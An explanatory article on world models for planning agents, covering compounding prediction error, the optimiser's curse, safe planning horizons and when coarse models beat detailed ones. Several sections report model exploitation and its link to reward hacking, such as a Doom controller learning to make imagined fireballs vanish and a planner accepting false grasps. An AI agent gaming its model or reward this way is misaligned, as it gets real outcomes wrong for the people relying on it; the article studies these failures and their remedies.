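# When simpler world models make AI agents safer planners than accurate complex ones

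## What are world models, and what do "simple", "accurate" and "safe" mean for them?

A world model is the part of an artificial agent that predicts the results of the agent's actions. This lets the agent compare several courses of action before choosing one. Robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs use such models, which engineers either write by hand from known physics or train on recorded experience. Researchers in reinforcement learning, control engineering and other fields have described conditions in which an agent does better, and sometimes acts more safely, with a crude model than with a more detailed and accurate one. Whether that is true in a given case depends a good deal on what "simple", "accurate" and "safe" mean, and people use all three words loosely.

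Researchers use "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) finds the term applied to predictive models of physics, video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict observations and actions together. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) narrows it with three properties: the predictions depend on the agent's action, the model can run forward for many steps, and something downstream uses the result to make a decision. Neither requires the model to copy the world in full.

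### A robot near a staircase

Suppose a robot delivers parcels on the upper floor of an office, along a corridor that passes the top of a staircase. Its state at each moment consists of its position, heading, speed and battery charge. It chooses an action, such as driving forward, turning or stopping. What happens is scored by a number called the reward, such as 1 for a delivered parcel and minus 10 for a fall down the stairs. The transition model, written P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ for a given state s and action a. On a dry floor, driving forward might take the robot straight ahead 98 times in 100 and skew it towards the stairs the other two.

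A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A planner is the procedure that searches the world model for the actions with the best predicted result. It usually weighs early rewards against late ones with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. So if the route along the edge of the stairs takes 15 steps and the route along the far wall takes 17, the edge route scores about 0.02 higher, provided the robot doesn't fall.

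If falls happen around the eighth step, roughly one fall in 590 trips would cancel that lead. A planner will therefore send the robot along the edge if its model estimates the chance of a fall at 1 in 1,000, but keep it to the wall if the estimate is 1 in 500.

The discount factor also sets the planning horizon, which is how many steps ahead the planner effectively counts. The horizon is about 1/(1−γ) steps, so γ = 0.99 gives about 100 steps. With γ = 0.95, it is about 20 steps, or two seconds if each step lasts a tenth of a second. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two discount factors that are easy to confuse. The first is part of the problem and is used to measure the agent's actual performance. The second is a planner setting that an engineer can lower without changing the problem or the model.

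### Two ways to use the model

In model predictive control, the agent searches over sequences of future actions, carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the result, and searches again. The experiments in *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026) use this method. Unless noted otherwise, the planner works out five actions, executes one, and replans at most 30 times.

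An agent that replans uses feedback, correcting its actions as new observations arrive. If a wheel slips and the robot drifts ten centimetres towards the stairs, the next plan starts from the robot's real position, so the model's mistake about the slip does little harm. But feedback can't help once an error has put the robot in a dead end, a state from which it can no longer reach the goal or safety. The bottom of the staircase is a dead end for a robot on wheels.

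Many of these planners also choose the whole sequence of actions without accounting for what the agent will observe along the way. *Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which going down always earns 20, while going up leads to one of two equally likely places. Each place requires a different second move to earn 30, and the wrong move earns nothing. An agent that checks where it is before its second move can always earn the 30. A planner that fixes both moves in advance values going up at only 15, so it goes down. Replanning after the first move doesn't recover the difference because the agent has already gone down.

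The other use of a model is to generate imagined experience for training a policy, which the agent then follows without any search. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call this background planning and the search at every step decision-time planning. They compared the two on tasks that need fast responses and found that, in modern versions, decision-time planning could match or beat background planning, both during learning and in transfer to new settings. A trained policy runs quickly, but it can keep the biases of the model that trained it, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models*. For example, a robot trained only on imagined dry floors may corner too fast on a wet one, and it may no longer have a model on board to correct.

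### What makes a model simple

A model is simple, or coarse, relative to an available alternative if it has fewer variables, fewer parameters or less physical detail.

The most direct way to simplify a world model is to drop variables. The delivery robot's model might track position and speed but leave out battery charge, tyre wear and the weight of the parcel. Another way is to keep the variables but make them coarser, so that the model works in one-metre squares instead of centimetres. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) defines this kind of grouping as a function that assigns each detailed state to a group, whose reward is a weighted average over its members. That average may be misleading if one square contains both solid floor and the top step of a staircase. According to *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), when the states in a group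 are similar enough, there is a limit to how much reward the coarse model's plan can lose in the original problem. Planning also tends to be faster because there are fewer states.

A world model can also represent time coarsely. *ExoPredicator* (2025), a study of robot planning, gives the example of a kettle. A robot should know that switching the kettle on eventually boils the water, so that it can chop vegetables in the meantime, but it doesn't need to track the temperature second by second.

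A model can also have fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A linear model computes the next state as a weighted sum of the current state and action. With four state variables and two motor commands, that takes 24 weights, while a neural network for the same job may have thousands or millions. A model can also simplify the physics or the graphics. It might treat the floor as having the same grip everywhere, or never draw a picture of the corridor. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, predicts only rewards, values and good moves, without reconstructing what the board or screen will look like. Zidan and colleagues note that this was enough for superhuman play in Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. MuZero is simple in what it predicts but not in its number of parameters, because its neural networks are large.

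A short planning horizon and a cautious objective are often called forms of simplicity, but neither changes the world model. With a short horizon, a robot's model can still be very detailed, but the planner counts only the next two seconds of its predictions, for example. Jiang and colleagues show that a shorter horizon limits the complexity of the policies a planner can end up with, but the model's predictions stay the same. (A coarser time step is different, because it changes the predictions.) A cautious objective might add a penalty for coming near the stairs, or use pessimism, which marks down plans that rely on predictions with little evidence behind them. A designer can add either to a crude model or a detailed one. If an agent with a crude model, a short horizon and a cautious objective behaves safely, that alone doesn't show which of the three is responsible.

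### Accuracy, and over which situations

One-step error compares the predicted next state with the actual one, starting from a true state each time. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the total gap between the predicted and true probabilities of the next state, averaged over the states and actions in the training data. If a robot driving forward from a given state skews two times in 100 and the model predicts one in 100, the error for that state and action is 0.02, which is 0.01 for skewing plus 0.01 for not skewing.

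Multi-step error measures how far the model's predictions are from reality after it has run on its own predictions for ten or fifty steps. Small mistakes can build up because each prediction becomes the input to the next. The error also depends on which actions the tester chooses, so a model that is accurate for a slow drive down the middle of the corridor may be inaccurate for a fast turn. A forecast score measures how good the model's probabilities are, instead of checking single predictions. A common one is the average logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened, over a chosen set of cases.

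A model can score well on any of these measures and still lead the planner to choose the wrong plan. Suppose the true chance of a fall on the edge route is 1 in 500 and the model's estimate is 1 in 1,000. The model's forecast score is then worse than a perfect forecaster's by about 0.0004 per trip, a difference too small to see on a chart, yet the planner picks the wrong route. Wang and colleagues call an error "decision critical" if it changes a safety-relevant choice, such as which plan ranks highest or which plans count as feasible. Whether an error is critical depends on the task and the planner as well as the model.

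A model's measured accuracy depends on the situations in which it is tested as much as on the error formula. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, studied a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block to a target. They divided the workspace into a grid and counted how often the block appeared in each cell in the training data. The model they started from succeeded in 80% of trials that began in cells with sparse data and 100% of those that began in cells with plentiful data. Its one-step predictions were also worse in the sparse cells. A single average would have hidden these differences. In a separate navigation task, further training cut one-step error by 93% with no detectable change in planning success. Calling a model "accurate" is therefore incomplete without saying how many steps ahead it predicts and in which situations.

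### Safety

Safety here means few constraint violations and limited worst-case loss. A constraint is a condition that the agent must respect regardless of reward, such as never crossing the top step. In the example above, the mistaken edge route lowers expected reward by only about 0.003 compared with the wall route, but it causes a fall every 500 trips. In a building with 1,000 deliveries a day, that is two falls a day.

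Worst-case loss is the largest shortfall over a stated range. Jiang and colleagues use the range of all states in which the agent might start. Control engineers often use an uncertainty set, which is a collection of possible real systems, and the plan has to work in all of them.

Safety depends on whether violations happen in the real system. Wang and colleagues warn that a planner can be unsafe even when its model predicts no violations, if the model omits the relevant event. A finite test without a collision also doesn't prove that the model covers every hazard.

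### Two sources of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model's data came from and the situations in which the agent uses the model. Sometimes the environment causes it, as when cleaners wax the corridor or someone changes the lighting. The tests in *Adapt for Planning, not just Prediction* include shifts in appearance (blur, darkness, colour) and in physics (mass and damping). In *stable-worldmodel* (2026), planning success on the block-pushing task fell sharply for most models under small visual changes. Prediction error rose as conditions became less familiar, but the errors on successful and failed plans largely overlapped, so prediction error would be a poor warning that a plan will fail.

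The planner can also cause a shift when nothing in the building has changed. Suppose engineers collected data by driving the robot down the middle of the corridor. The planner finds a shortcut along the edge and takes the robot where the model has almost no data. In Ross and Bagnell's simulated helicopter example, the model fits well near the path an expert flew, but the learned policy flies elsewhere. They measure the mismatch by dividing how often the new policy visits each state-action pair by how often that pair appears in the data, then taking the largest ratio. If a certain move at the edge makes up 10% of the robot's steps but only 0.1% of the data, the largest ratio is at least 100. When the planner favours such places only because the model is wrong about them, this is called model exploitation.

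The two sources of shift need different fixes. Engineers can reduce the shift the planner causes by running the current policy, recording what happens and refitting the model. Ross and Bagnell's method collects half of its new data this way. But data collected this way in a dry corridor, however much there is, won't cover a change in the environment, such as the cleaners waxing the floor.

### Three comparisons

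When someone claims that a simple model beat an accurate one, it helps to ask what the simple model was up against.

Planning with a simple model cannot achieve a higher expected reward than solving the true model exactly. The best policy for the true model is by definition the one with the highest expected reward in the real environment, so a simple model's policy can at most tie with it. This argument assumes that the planner uses the right reward and discount factor and finishes its search. It also concerns averages, so it doesn't guarantee the fewest falls unless the reward penalizes falls properly.

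*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) includes an experiment in which an agent works through a 12-step simulated project, gaining points for what it ships and losing them for bugs and accumulated debt. Planning three steps ahead scored 7.5, both with the true rules and with a synthesized program that stood in for them. That score is a practical ceiling rather than a proven maximum, because three steps of lookahead do not solve a 12-step task exactly. A simple reactive rule with no model scored 5.0. Planning two steps ahead with a language model guessing each next state scored 0.0, worse than not planning, though this may be partly due to unreadable replies, which the software treated as "nothing changes".

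A fairer comparison would train the 24-weight linear model and a neural network on the same 1,000 trips. The linear model is probably misspecified, meaning that its form cannot match the real system however much data it gets. The network is flexible enough to come closer, but also to learn patterns that appear in those trips only by chance. Ross and Bagnell split a model's error along these lines, into the part that the best model of its form would still make and the part that comes from limited data. The second part typically grows with the complexity of the form and shrinks as data accumulate, so either model could be more accurate.

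The last comparison is between two models that are both wrong after a shift. The corridor now has wax on it, and neither model was trained on waxed floors. A model that ignores the floor's appearance may predict about as well as before, while a network that learned to judge grip from the floor's shine makes large errors. But the robot may need to predict grip, in which case the simpler model could send it over the edge. Test scores from the dry corridor don't show which of these will happen.

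The result of the comparison with the true model is already known, and no office robot has the true model anyway. Someone estimated the robot's model from limited data, and the building has changed since. The other two comparisons are still open questions.

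## How does planning turn small model errors into bad plans?

A planner uses its world model to score many plans and picks the one with the highest score. If the scores contain errors, the chosen plan often ranks first partly because its score is too high. So a model whose errors are small on average can still be badly wrong about the plan the agent carries out.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose the delivery robot has to get through one of ten doors, each of which opens 70% of the time. The robot has tried each door four times, and its model predicts that a door will open as often as it did in those tries. The chance that a given door opened all four times is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The chance that at least one of the ten did so is 1 − (1 − 0.7⁴)¹⁰, or about 94%. The planner will therefore nearly always choose a door that the model predicts will open every time, even though that door really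 opens 70% of the time.

This mistake is harmless when all the doors are equally good. But suppose there is an eleventh door that opens 80% of the time, and the robot has tried it so often that the model's estimate is almost exactly right. The planner now picks a worse door whenever any of the other ten has a perfect record, which again has a probability of about 94%.

Each door's record is right on average, and the overestimate comes from choosing the highest. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis. In its simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so the decision-maker should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With a hundred such options, the figure would be about 2.5. Searching over more options makes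 the overestimate larger, even though the individual estimates are no worse.

Planners search through far more than ten options. Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, describe a common method that tries 512 action sequences in each of six rounds, looking three steps ahead, which takes 9,216 evaluations of the world model for every action. They point out that some of these evaluations concern situations and actions that never came up in training, where the model has to extrapolate. (Their own planner subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, a form of pessimism.)

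Model errors can change the plan only when they differ from one option to another. If the model overrated every door by ten percentage points, the planner would still choose the same door. More data shrinks these differences. If the robot had tried each of the ten doors 20 times, the chance of any perfect record would be under 1%. A hierarchical Bayesian analysis can also correct the estimates. Smith and Winkler used one, and *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions a paper from a year later that did the same. The analysis pulls each estimate towards what is typical of the group, so a door that opened four times out of four might get an estimate of 75% instead of 100%.

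### How errors build up over several steps

How far errors can build up over a plan depends on the one-step error, which was 0.02 in the earlier example of the skewing robot. Half of that, 0.01, is the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. This share is called the total variation distance, or δ in the rest of this section.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) calculates how far the predicted future can drift from the real one. It measures their overlap, the share of probability on which they agree. If δ is never more than 0.01, the overlap is at least 99% after one step, and each later step keeps at least 99% of the remaining overlap. At least about 90% is left after 10 steps, 61% after 50 and 37% after 100. These are worst cases, and a real model may do much better if its errors cancel out.

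The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, turns this kind of drift into a limit on lost reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for any policy

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²)

V is the policy's expected total discounted reward in the real environment, and V̂ is the model's prediction of that total. ε_R is the largest error in predicted reward, and ε_T is the largest one-step error, so δ is half of ε_T. If the model predicts rewards correctly, the first term is zero. If h is the planning horizon, 1/(1−γ), the second term equals h(h−1)δ. This term grows roughly with the square of the horizon because a longer plan has more steps where an error can occur, and each error can affect more of the reward that follows.

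With δ at 0.01, the limit is 0.9 for a horizon of 10 steps and 99 for a horizon of 100. A policy can earn at most h, the number of steps, so the lemma is almost uninformative at 100 steps.

Lobel and Parr found that the usual proof overcounts errors. It counts a new 1% of the total probability as misplaced at every step, which eventually adds up to more than 100%. But a predicted future that has already diverged from the real one can't diverge again. After correcting for this, and assuming the rewards are accurate, the limit on the error is h − h/(1+(h−1)δ), where h is the number of steps and δ is the model's error per step. With a 1% error per step, the limit is 0.83 for 10 steps and about 50 for 100 steps. They also constructed a case that reaches this limit exactly, so improving the formula requires further assumptions about the model or the task. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective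 Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress has to come from how engineers train models.

The lemma compares one policy's real and predicted values, but a planner chooses between policies. In the worst case, the model's prediction is too low for the best policy by the lemma's full limit and too high for another policy by the same amount. Lobel and Parr show that the planner's choice can therefore fall short of the best policy by up to twice the limit.

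### When two models disagree about which plan is better

A planner can choose the best plan even if its scores are inaccurate, as long as they put the plans in the right order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty et al., 2026) builds a theory of model exploitation on this point. It defines two transition models as exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, which it calls a value inversion. The staircase example contains such a pair, because the model that underestimated the chance of a fall ranked the edge route above the wall route.

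They prove that an imperfect model must produce at least one inversion on any sufficiently rich set of policies, with two exceptions. One is a model that ranks every policy in the set correctly despite its errors. The other is a model in which all the policies are equally good. A set is rich enough if it contains some policy that chooses its actions at random, together with every small adjustment to that policy's probabilities. For example, if the set contains a policy under which a robot takes the edge route 30% of the time, it also contains policies under which the robot takes it 30.1% or 29.9% of the time.

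To follow the proof, it helps to picture each policy as a point on a map and its value as the height of the land there. The real environment and the model give two different landscapes over the same map. Wherever their directions of steepest climb differ, some small step goes uphill in one landscape and downhill in the other. The policies at the two ends of that step form an inverted pair.

This is avoidable only if the two directions match throughout the region. But a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its probabilities, so the values of policies in any small region determine the values of all policies. If the directions match throughout even a small region, the two models must therefore rank all policies identically.

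The result still holds if we consider only the policies within a fixed margin of the best one, however small the margin, or only the policies that hardly ever act at random.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues also compare model exploitation with reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a flawed reward function but badly on the intended one. Choosing a suitable second reward function turns any case of model exploitation into a case of reward hacking, but not every case of reward hacking can be rewritten as model exploitation. For instance, if the reward depends only on the agent's action and two policies each repeat a single action, an error in the reward can change which policy ranks higher, but an error about the next state can't.

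For a finite list of policies, an earlier theorem by Joar Skalse and colleagues guarantees, under mild conditions, that some imperfect reward function is safe from hacking. There is no matching guarantee for world models, and we don't yet know what conditions would provide one.

The impossibility result proves only that an inversion exists, not that it is large or that a planner will find it. Two policies whose values differ by a millionth of a point could satisfy the definition, and choosing the wrong one would hardly matter. The result also applies to both detailed and coarse models, since both are imperfect.

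### The safe horizon

To separate harmless inversions from serious ones, Bhamidipaty and colleagues introduce a tolerance, ε. A pair of models is ε-exploitable if there are two policies such that one model prefers the first by more than ε and the other model prefers the second by more than ε. They then calculate how far ahead a planner can count before this becomes possible. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model has them right, and δ is the largest share of probability that it misplaces for any state and action. No inversion larger than ε can occur if the planning horizon is at most

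H(ε, δ) = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

The derivation starts from Lobel and Parr's limit on how much a policy's real and predicted values can differ. If the two models rank two policies in opposite orders, each by more than ε, the errors in the policies' predicted values must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one error is larger than ε. Such an inversion is therefore impossible when the limit is no larger than ε. Setting the limit equal to ε and solving for the horizon gives H.

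When ε = 1, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. The safe horizon is then 11 steps for δ = 0.01 and 101 steps for δ = 0.0001, so a model a hundred times more accurate lets the planner look about nine times as far ahead.

The formula is exact in the sense that, beyond this horizon, some pair of models has an inversion larger than ε. The proof uses an example with a dead end. For instance, a robot might earn 1 at every step until it falls down the stairs, and nothing after that. One route is safe and the other carries a 1% risk of a fall at each step, but the model swaps them, so the planner chooses the risky one. With a horizon of 11 steps, the safe route is worth 11 and the risky one 10, so the mistake loses 1 unit of reward. With a horizon of 100 steps, the routes are worth 100 and about 50, so a model error of one percentage point per step loses the robot about half its reward.

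A looser rule is easier to remember: the horizon is safe if it is below √(ε/δ). Turned around, it says that the worst inversion is of the order of δ times the square of the horizon. Compare a model with δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 10 steps with a more accurate one, δ = 0.001, and a horizon of 100 steps. The rule gives worst inversions of about 1 and 10, which seems to count against the accurate model. But the most a policy can earn is 10 in one case and 100 in the other, so the worst inversion is a tenth of the attainable reward in both. (The exact figures are 0.83 and 9.0, or 8% and 9%.)

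The planning horizon therefore depends on how the designer sets the tolerance. If the designer accepts a loss of up to 10% of the attainable reward, whatever the horizon, the same calculation gives a horizon of about 12 steps for δ = 0.01 and about 1,100 for δ = 0.0001, so the horizon grows almost in proportion to accuracy. A percentage tolerance might be reasonable for late parcels, but a fixed tolerance seems more sensible for falls, because a fall does the same damage however far ahead the robot was planning.

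The theorem is a reason to prefer short horizons and small errors, but not coarse models as such, since the formula contains no term for the number of variables or parameters. At any given horizon, a detailed model with a smaller δ has a better guarantee than a coarse model with a larger one. A coarse model has the better guarantee only if its errors are smaller, which may happen when data are scarce. (Jiang and colleagues found that shorter horizons are also better when data are scarce.) Short horizons have a drawback too, since a planner that counts only the next two seconds will miss a danger five seconds away.

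The theorem is also hard to apply to a real robot. It assumes a finite number of states and actions, and δ is the worst error anywhere, whereas engineers usually measure the average error. A model that is 99.9% accurate on average might be completely wrong about one kind of event. Then δ is 1, and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is only two steps. The inversion that the theorem allows also grows with the range of the rewards. If rewards run from −10 for a fall to 1 for a delivery, the range and the allowed inversion are both 11 times as large.

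### Making the imagined game less predictable

The best-known early example of model exploitation comes from Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), an earlier paper also called *World Models*. It used a version of the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs thrown by monsters. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. As *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts, one neural network learned to compress the game's images and another learned to predict how the compressed images change. A much smaller network, the controller, then learned to play in the simulated game that these predictions produced.

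The controller sometimes learned tricks that don't work in the real game. It moved so that the world model's monsters never fired, or so that fireballs vanished as they formed.

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the imagined game more random. The predicting network doesn't give a single next image but a range of possibilities with probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how widely the game samples from that range. They trained the controller at several temperatures and averaged its score over 100 real games at each:

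| Temperature | Score in the imagined game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moved at random scored 210 in the real game. At the two lowest temperatures, the controller played almost perfectly in the imagined game but slightly worse than random in the real one. At 1.15 it did better in the real game than in the imagined one, and at 1.30 its real score fell again. Scores varied widely between games (the standard deviation at 1.15 was 556), so the exact best temperature is uncertain, but the jump between 0.50 and 1.00 is too large to be luck in those games.

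Cheating explains only part of the failure at low temperature. At 0.10, the imagined monsters didn't fire whatever the controller did, because the game kept to the most likely predictions, which left out the fireballs. The controller therefore never learned to dodge. At higher temperatures, the monsters fired again. Higher temperatures also made the model's flaws less dependable, and the conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), says that this helps stop the controller from exploiting them.

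The world model in this experiment had the same design and number of parameters at every temperature, so the result was not a success for crude models, though people sometimes cite it as one. The temperature changed how much the controller could rely on any single prediction.

### Longer plans and imagined grasps

More recent experiments have tested what happens when a planner looks further ahead in a learned model. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a world model that combines a memory of past observations with a structure borrowed from the physics of energy. Its planner normally searches six steps ahead and replans after every action. In one experiment on four simulated control tasks, the researchers left the trained model alone and changed only the number of steps searched:

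| Task | Score at 6 steps | Best score | Score at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 58.9 | 63.6 (12 steps) | 61.7 |
| Running | 184.4 | 196.2 (14 steps) | 168.1 |
| Spinning an object with a finger | 254.0 | 254.0 (6 steps) | 36.0 |
| Reaching with a jointed arm | 150.6 | 150.6 (6 steps) | 126.0 |

Planning further ahead helped slightly on two tasks, but only up to a point. At 20 steps, three of the four scores were lower than at six steps, and the score on the finger task fell by 86%. The model's prediction error on that task rose from 0.72 after three steps to 2.53 after seven and 11.55 after 20, so the planner was relying on much worse predictions.

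Compounding error probably explains only part of the loss. Some may come from a weaker search, because the planner sampled the same number of action sequences at every horizon, and good 20-step sequences are harder to find by sampling than good six-step ones. The experiment also doesn't test the theorem directly, because it varied the number of steps searched, while the safe horizon comes from the discount factor. It still supports the practical advice that a planner shouldn't look further ahead simply because it can.

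A second test in *HaM-World* compared how well the HaM-World model and a rival, TD-MPC2, ranked plans. Both models were given the same 600 starting situations, with the same 64 candidate plans in each, and every candidate was then run in the simulator to find the best one. HaM-World, which had smaller prediction errors over the five to seven steps that matter here, picked the best plan 33% of the time, against 15% for TD-MPC2. It also lost about half as much reward by choosing wrongly. In this case, the more accurate model made fewer ranking mistakes.

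When a planner exploits a flaw in its model, one option is to correct the model. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze in which the model lets an agent pass through a wall and reach the goal in three steps instead of seven. According to the paper, exploitation tends to be concentrated where the model is uncertain, so the method generates pairs of imagined paths from those places, collects judgments of which path in each pair is more physically realistic, and retrains the model on those judgments.

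In ten-by-ten mazes, 1,600 answers raised the model's accuracy from 87.6% to 97.2% when the pairs were chosen by uncertainty, and to 93.2% when they were chosen without regard to it. A program that knew the true rules supplied the answers, so people might do less well. These figures measure prediction rather than planning.

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, trained a planner entirely inside a fixed world model of a robot arm that has to pick up a cube and move it to a target. When they examined the failures, they found that the gripper would miss the cube, but the model would predict that the cube moved with it. A better search can't solve this problem, because the model already predicts that the plan will succeed.

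Researchers ran the planner, recorded what really happened, trained the world model further on the recordings, and retrained the planner. Success on the nearer targets rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with one world model and from 85.3% to 93.3% with another. An arm that does nothing succeeds in 56% of these trials, so these figures understate the gains. Success above that baseline, as a share of the remaining 44%, rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with the first model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with the second.

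The false grasps became much less common with the first model, but Sommer and Schilling say that the correction only reduces exploitation and that they can't yet predict when it will return. The improvement came from giving the model better information about contact between the gripper and the cube, not from simplifying it. A coarser model that left out contact would have ruled out false grasps, but the planner couldn't have used it to plan real ones.

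## When do limited data favour a coarser model?

A coarse model can predict better than a detailed one when engineers fit both to the same small set of observations. The detailed model has more quantities to estimate, so it has less data for each. Its errors from chance variation in the data can exceed the errors the coarse model makes by ignoring real differences.

### Ten doors, one number

Suppose the robot has tried each of ten doors four times, as before, but the doors' true opening rates vary around 70%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. A detailed model estimates a separate rate for each door from that door's four tries. A coarse model estimates one rate from all 40 tries and applies it to every door.

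If a try counts as 1 when the door opens and 0 when it doesn't, its variance is about 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Averaging n tries divides this variance by n. With 4 tries, the detailed model's typical error is √(0.21/4), or about 0.23. With 40 tries, the coarse model's variance is 0.21/40, or about 0.005. Ignoring the differences between doors adds a squared error of 0.05², or 0.0025. The coarse model's typical error is the square root of the total, about 0.09.

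Statisticians call the error from luck variance, and the error that would remain with unlimited data bias. More tries reduce the variance of both models but leave the coarse model's bias where it was:

| Tries per door | Typical error, ten numbers | Typical error, one number |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 76 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The detailed model becomes more accurate than the coarser one only after about 76 tries per door. If the doors differed more, with a standard deviation of ten points, about 19 tries would be enough.

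A model with worse estimates can still produce a better plan, though. If the robot has to choose among these ten doors, the coarse model gives it no reason to prefer any of them, and it gets through 70% of the time. The detailed model's estimates are far worse, but it sends the robot to a door with a perfect record, and such a door actually opens about 71% of the time.

The result changes if the robot can also choose an eleventh door that it knows opens 80% of the time. With the detailed model, the robot nearly always skips that door because of the optimiser's curse, and it gets through about 72% of the time. With the coarse model, it chooses the eleventh door about 94% of the time and gets through about 79% of the time. The coarse model helps here because the robot has to compare a well-understood option with several poorly understood ones.

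### How coarse should the map be?

Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the same trade-off for planning over many steps. An agent groups its detailed states, fits a transition model to the groups, and follows the plan that is best in that model. With high probability, the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy is at most

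2h² × (A + E)

where h is the planning horizon. A is the approximation error, which comes from treating different states as the same:

A = ε_R + γ h R_max ε_T / 2

ε_R is the largest gap between a group's average reward and the reward of any state in it. ε_T is the corresponding gap for the chances of moving to each of the other groups, and R_max is the largest possible reward. However much data the agent collects, A stays the same. E is the estimation error, which comes from having limited data:

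E = h R_max √( log(2Km/p) / 2n )

K is the number of groups, m is the number of actions, and p is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. The most important quantity is n, the number of records for the group-action pair with the fewest. Merging states increases n and reduces K, so E falls, but A usually rises.

Suppose the robot's floor plan has 1,000 small squares, which engineers could merge into ten zones. The robot has four actions and 40,000 recorded moves, spread evenly. That gives ten records for each action in each square, or 1,000 for each action in each zone. With p at 5%, a model that uses squares has an E equal to 77% of the most a policy can earn, compared with 6% for a model that uses zones.

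If the squares describe the floor exactly and the rewards are right, the bound is lower for the zones as long as merging squares misplaces less than about 72% of the probability at every square. With 4 million recorded moves, that limit falls to about 7%. These figures are useful only for comparing the two maps, because at a horizon of 100 steps the factor 2h² makes the bound more than a thousand times larger than the most the robot could earn.

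Engineers rarely know A in advance, and measuring it directly takes the detailed data they lack. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh propose a test that doesn't require knowing A. The agent plans with the zones, then uses its records for the squares to recalculate each predicted value one step ahead. If any recalculated value differs from the original by at least twice the squares' estimation error, the agent switches to the squares; otherwise it keeps the zones. They prove that the chosen map's loss bound is close to the better map's, up to a factor that grows in proportion to the horizon. The proof requires the finer map to subdivide the coarser one. With more than two maps, the agent has to start from the coarsest.

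### When the true form of the model loses

In a fisheries study, a simple model did better than one with exactly the right form. Ludwig and Walters (1985), in *Are Age-Structured Models Appropriate for Catch-Effort Data?*, simulated fisheries with an age-structured model, which allows for the years that pass before young fish join the catch. They then fitted the same age-structured model and a simple production model, which tracks the total mass of fish and ignores age, to the simulated records of catch and fishing effort. They used each fitted model to set the level of fishing.

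The production model usually set fishing effort at least as well as the age-structured model did. The age-structured model did better when the records were unusually informative, with large changes in fishing effort and stock size. Variation in conditions therefore matters more than the number of years on record. If boats fish at about the same rate every year, a large, slow-growing stock and a small, fast-growing one can produce similar catches, and the age-structured model's extra parameters then mostly fit noise.

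Later evidence from fisheries is less favourable to simple models. *Cost-benefit analysis of ecosystem modelling to support fisheries management* (Holden, Plagányi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2017 study in which Catherine Dichmont and colleagues examined a fishery with several species. The benefits of age-structured models outweighed the cost of building them and collecting their data. Simpler methods either let stocks run down or needed such cautious catch limits that boats gave up fish they could safely have caught. This result is compatible with Ludwig and Walters's, because they gave both models the same data, while Dichmont's team gave the detailed model extra data. Holden and colleagues note that the 2017 study didn't separate the value of the model from the value of the data.

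### Limiting the planner instead

Engineers can also leave the world model as it is and restrict the plans. In their paper on planning horizons, Jiang and colleagues prove that a planner with a horizon of h steps, in a problem whose true horizon is H steps, loses with high probability at most

R_max (H − h) + 2 R_max h² √( log(2Nm|Π|/p) / 2n )

R_max (H − h) is the loss from planning over too short a horizon, and it is zero when the planner's horizon h equals the problem's horizon H. The rest is the loss from planning with an estimated model. It shrinks as n, the number of records per state and action, increases, and it grows with the square of h. N is the number of states, and m and p are defined as before.

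|Π| is the number of policies that could be the best one under some transition model, given the rewards and the planner's discount factor. A planner that counts only the immediate reward chooses the same policy whatever the transition model predicts, so |Π| is 1 and errors in the transition model can't mislead it. With ten states and two actions there are 1,024 possible policies, and at long horizons at least 256 of them could be the best. The longer the horizon, the more policies the planner can choose between on the strength of chance patterns in the data.

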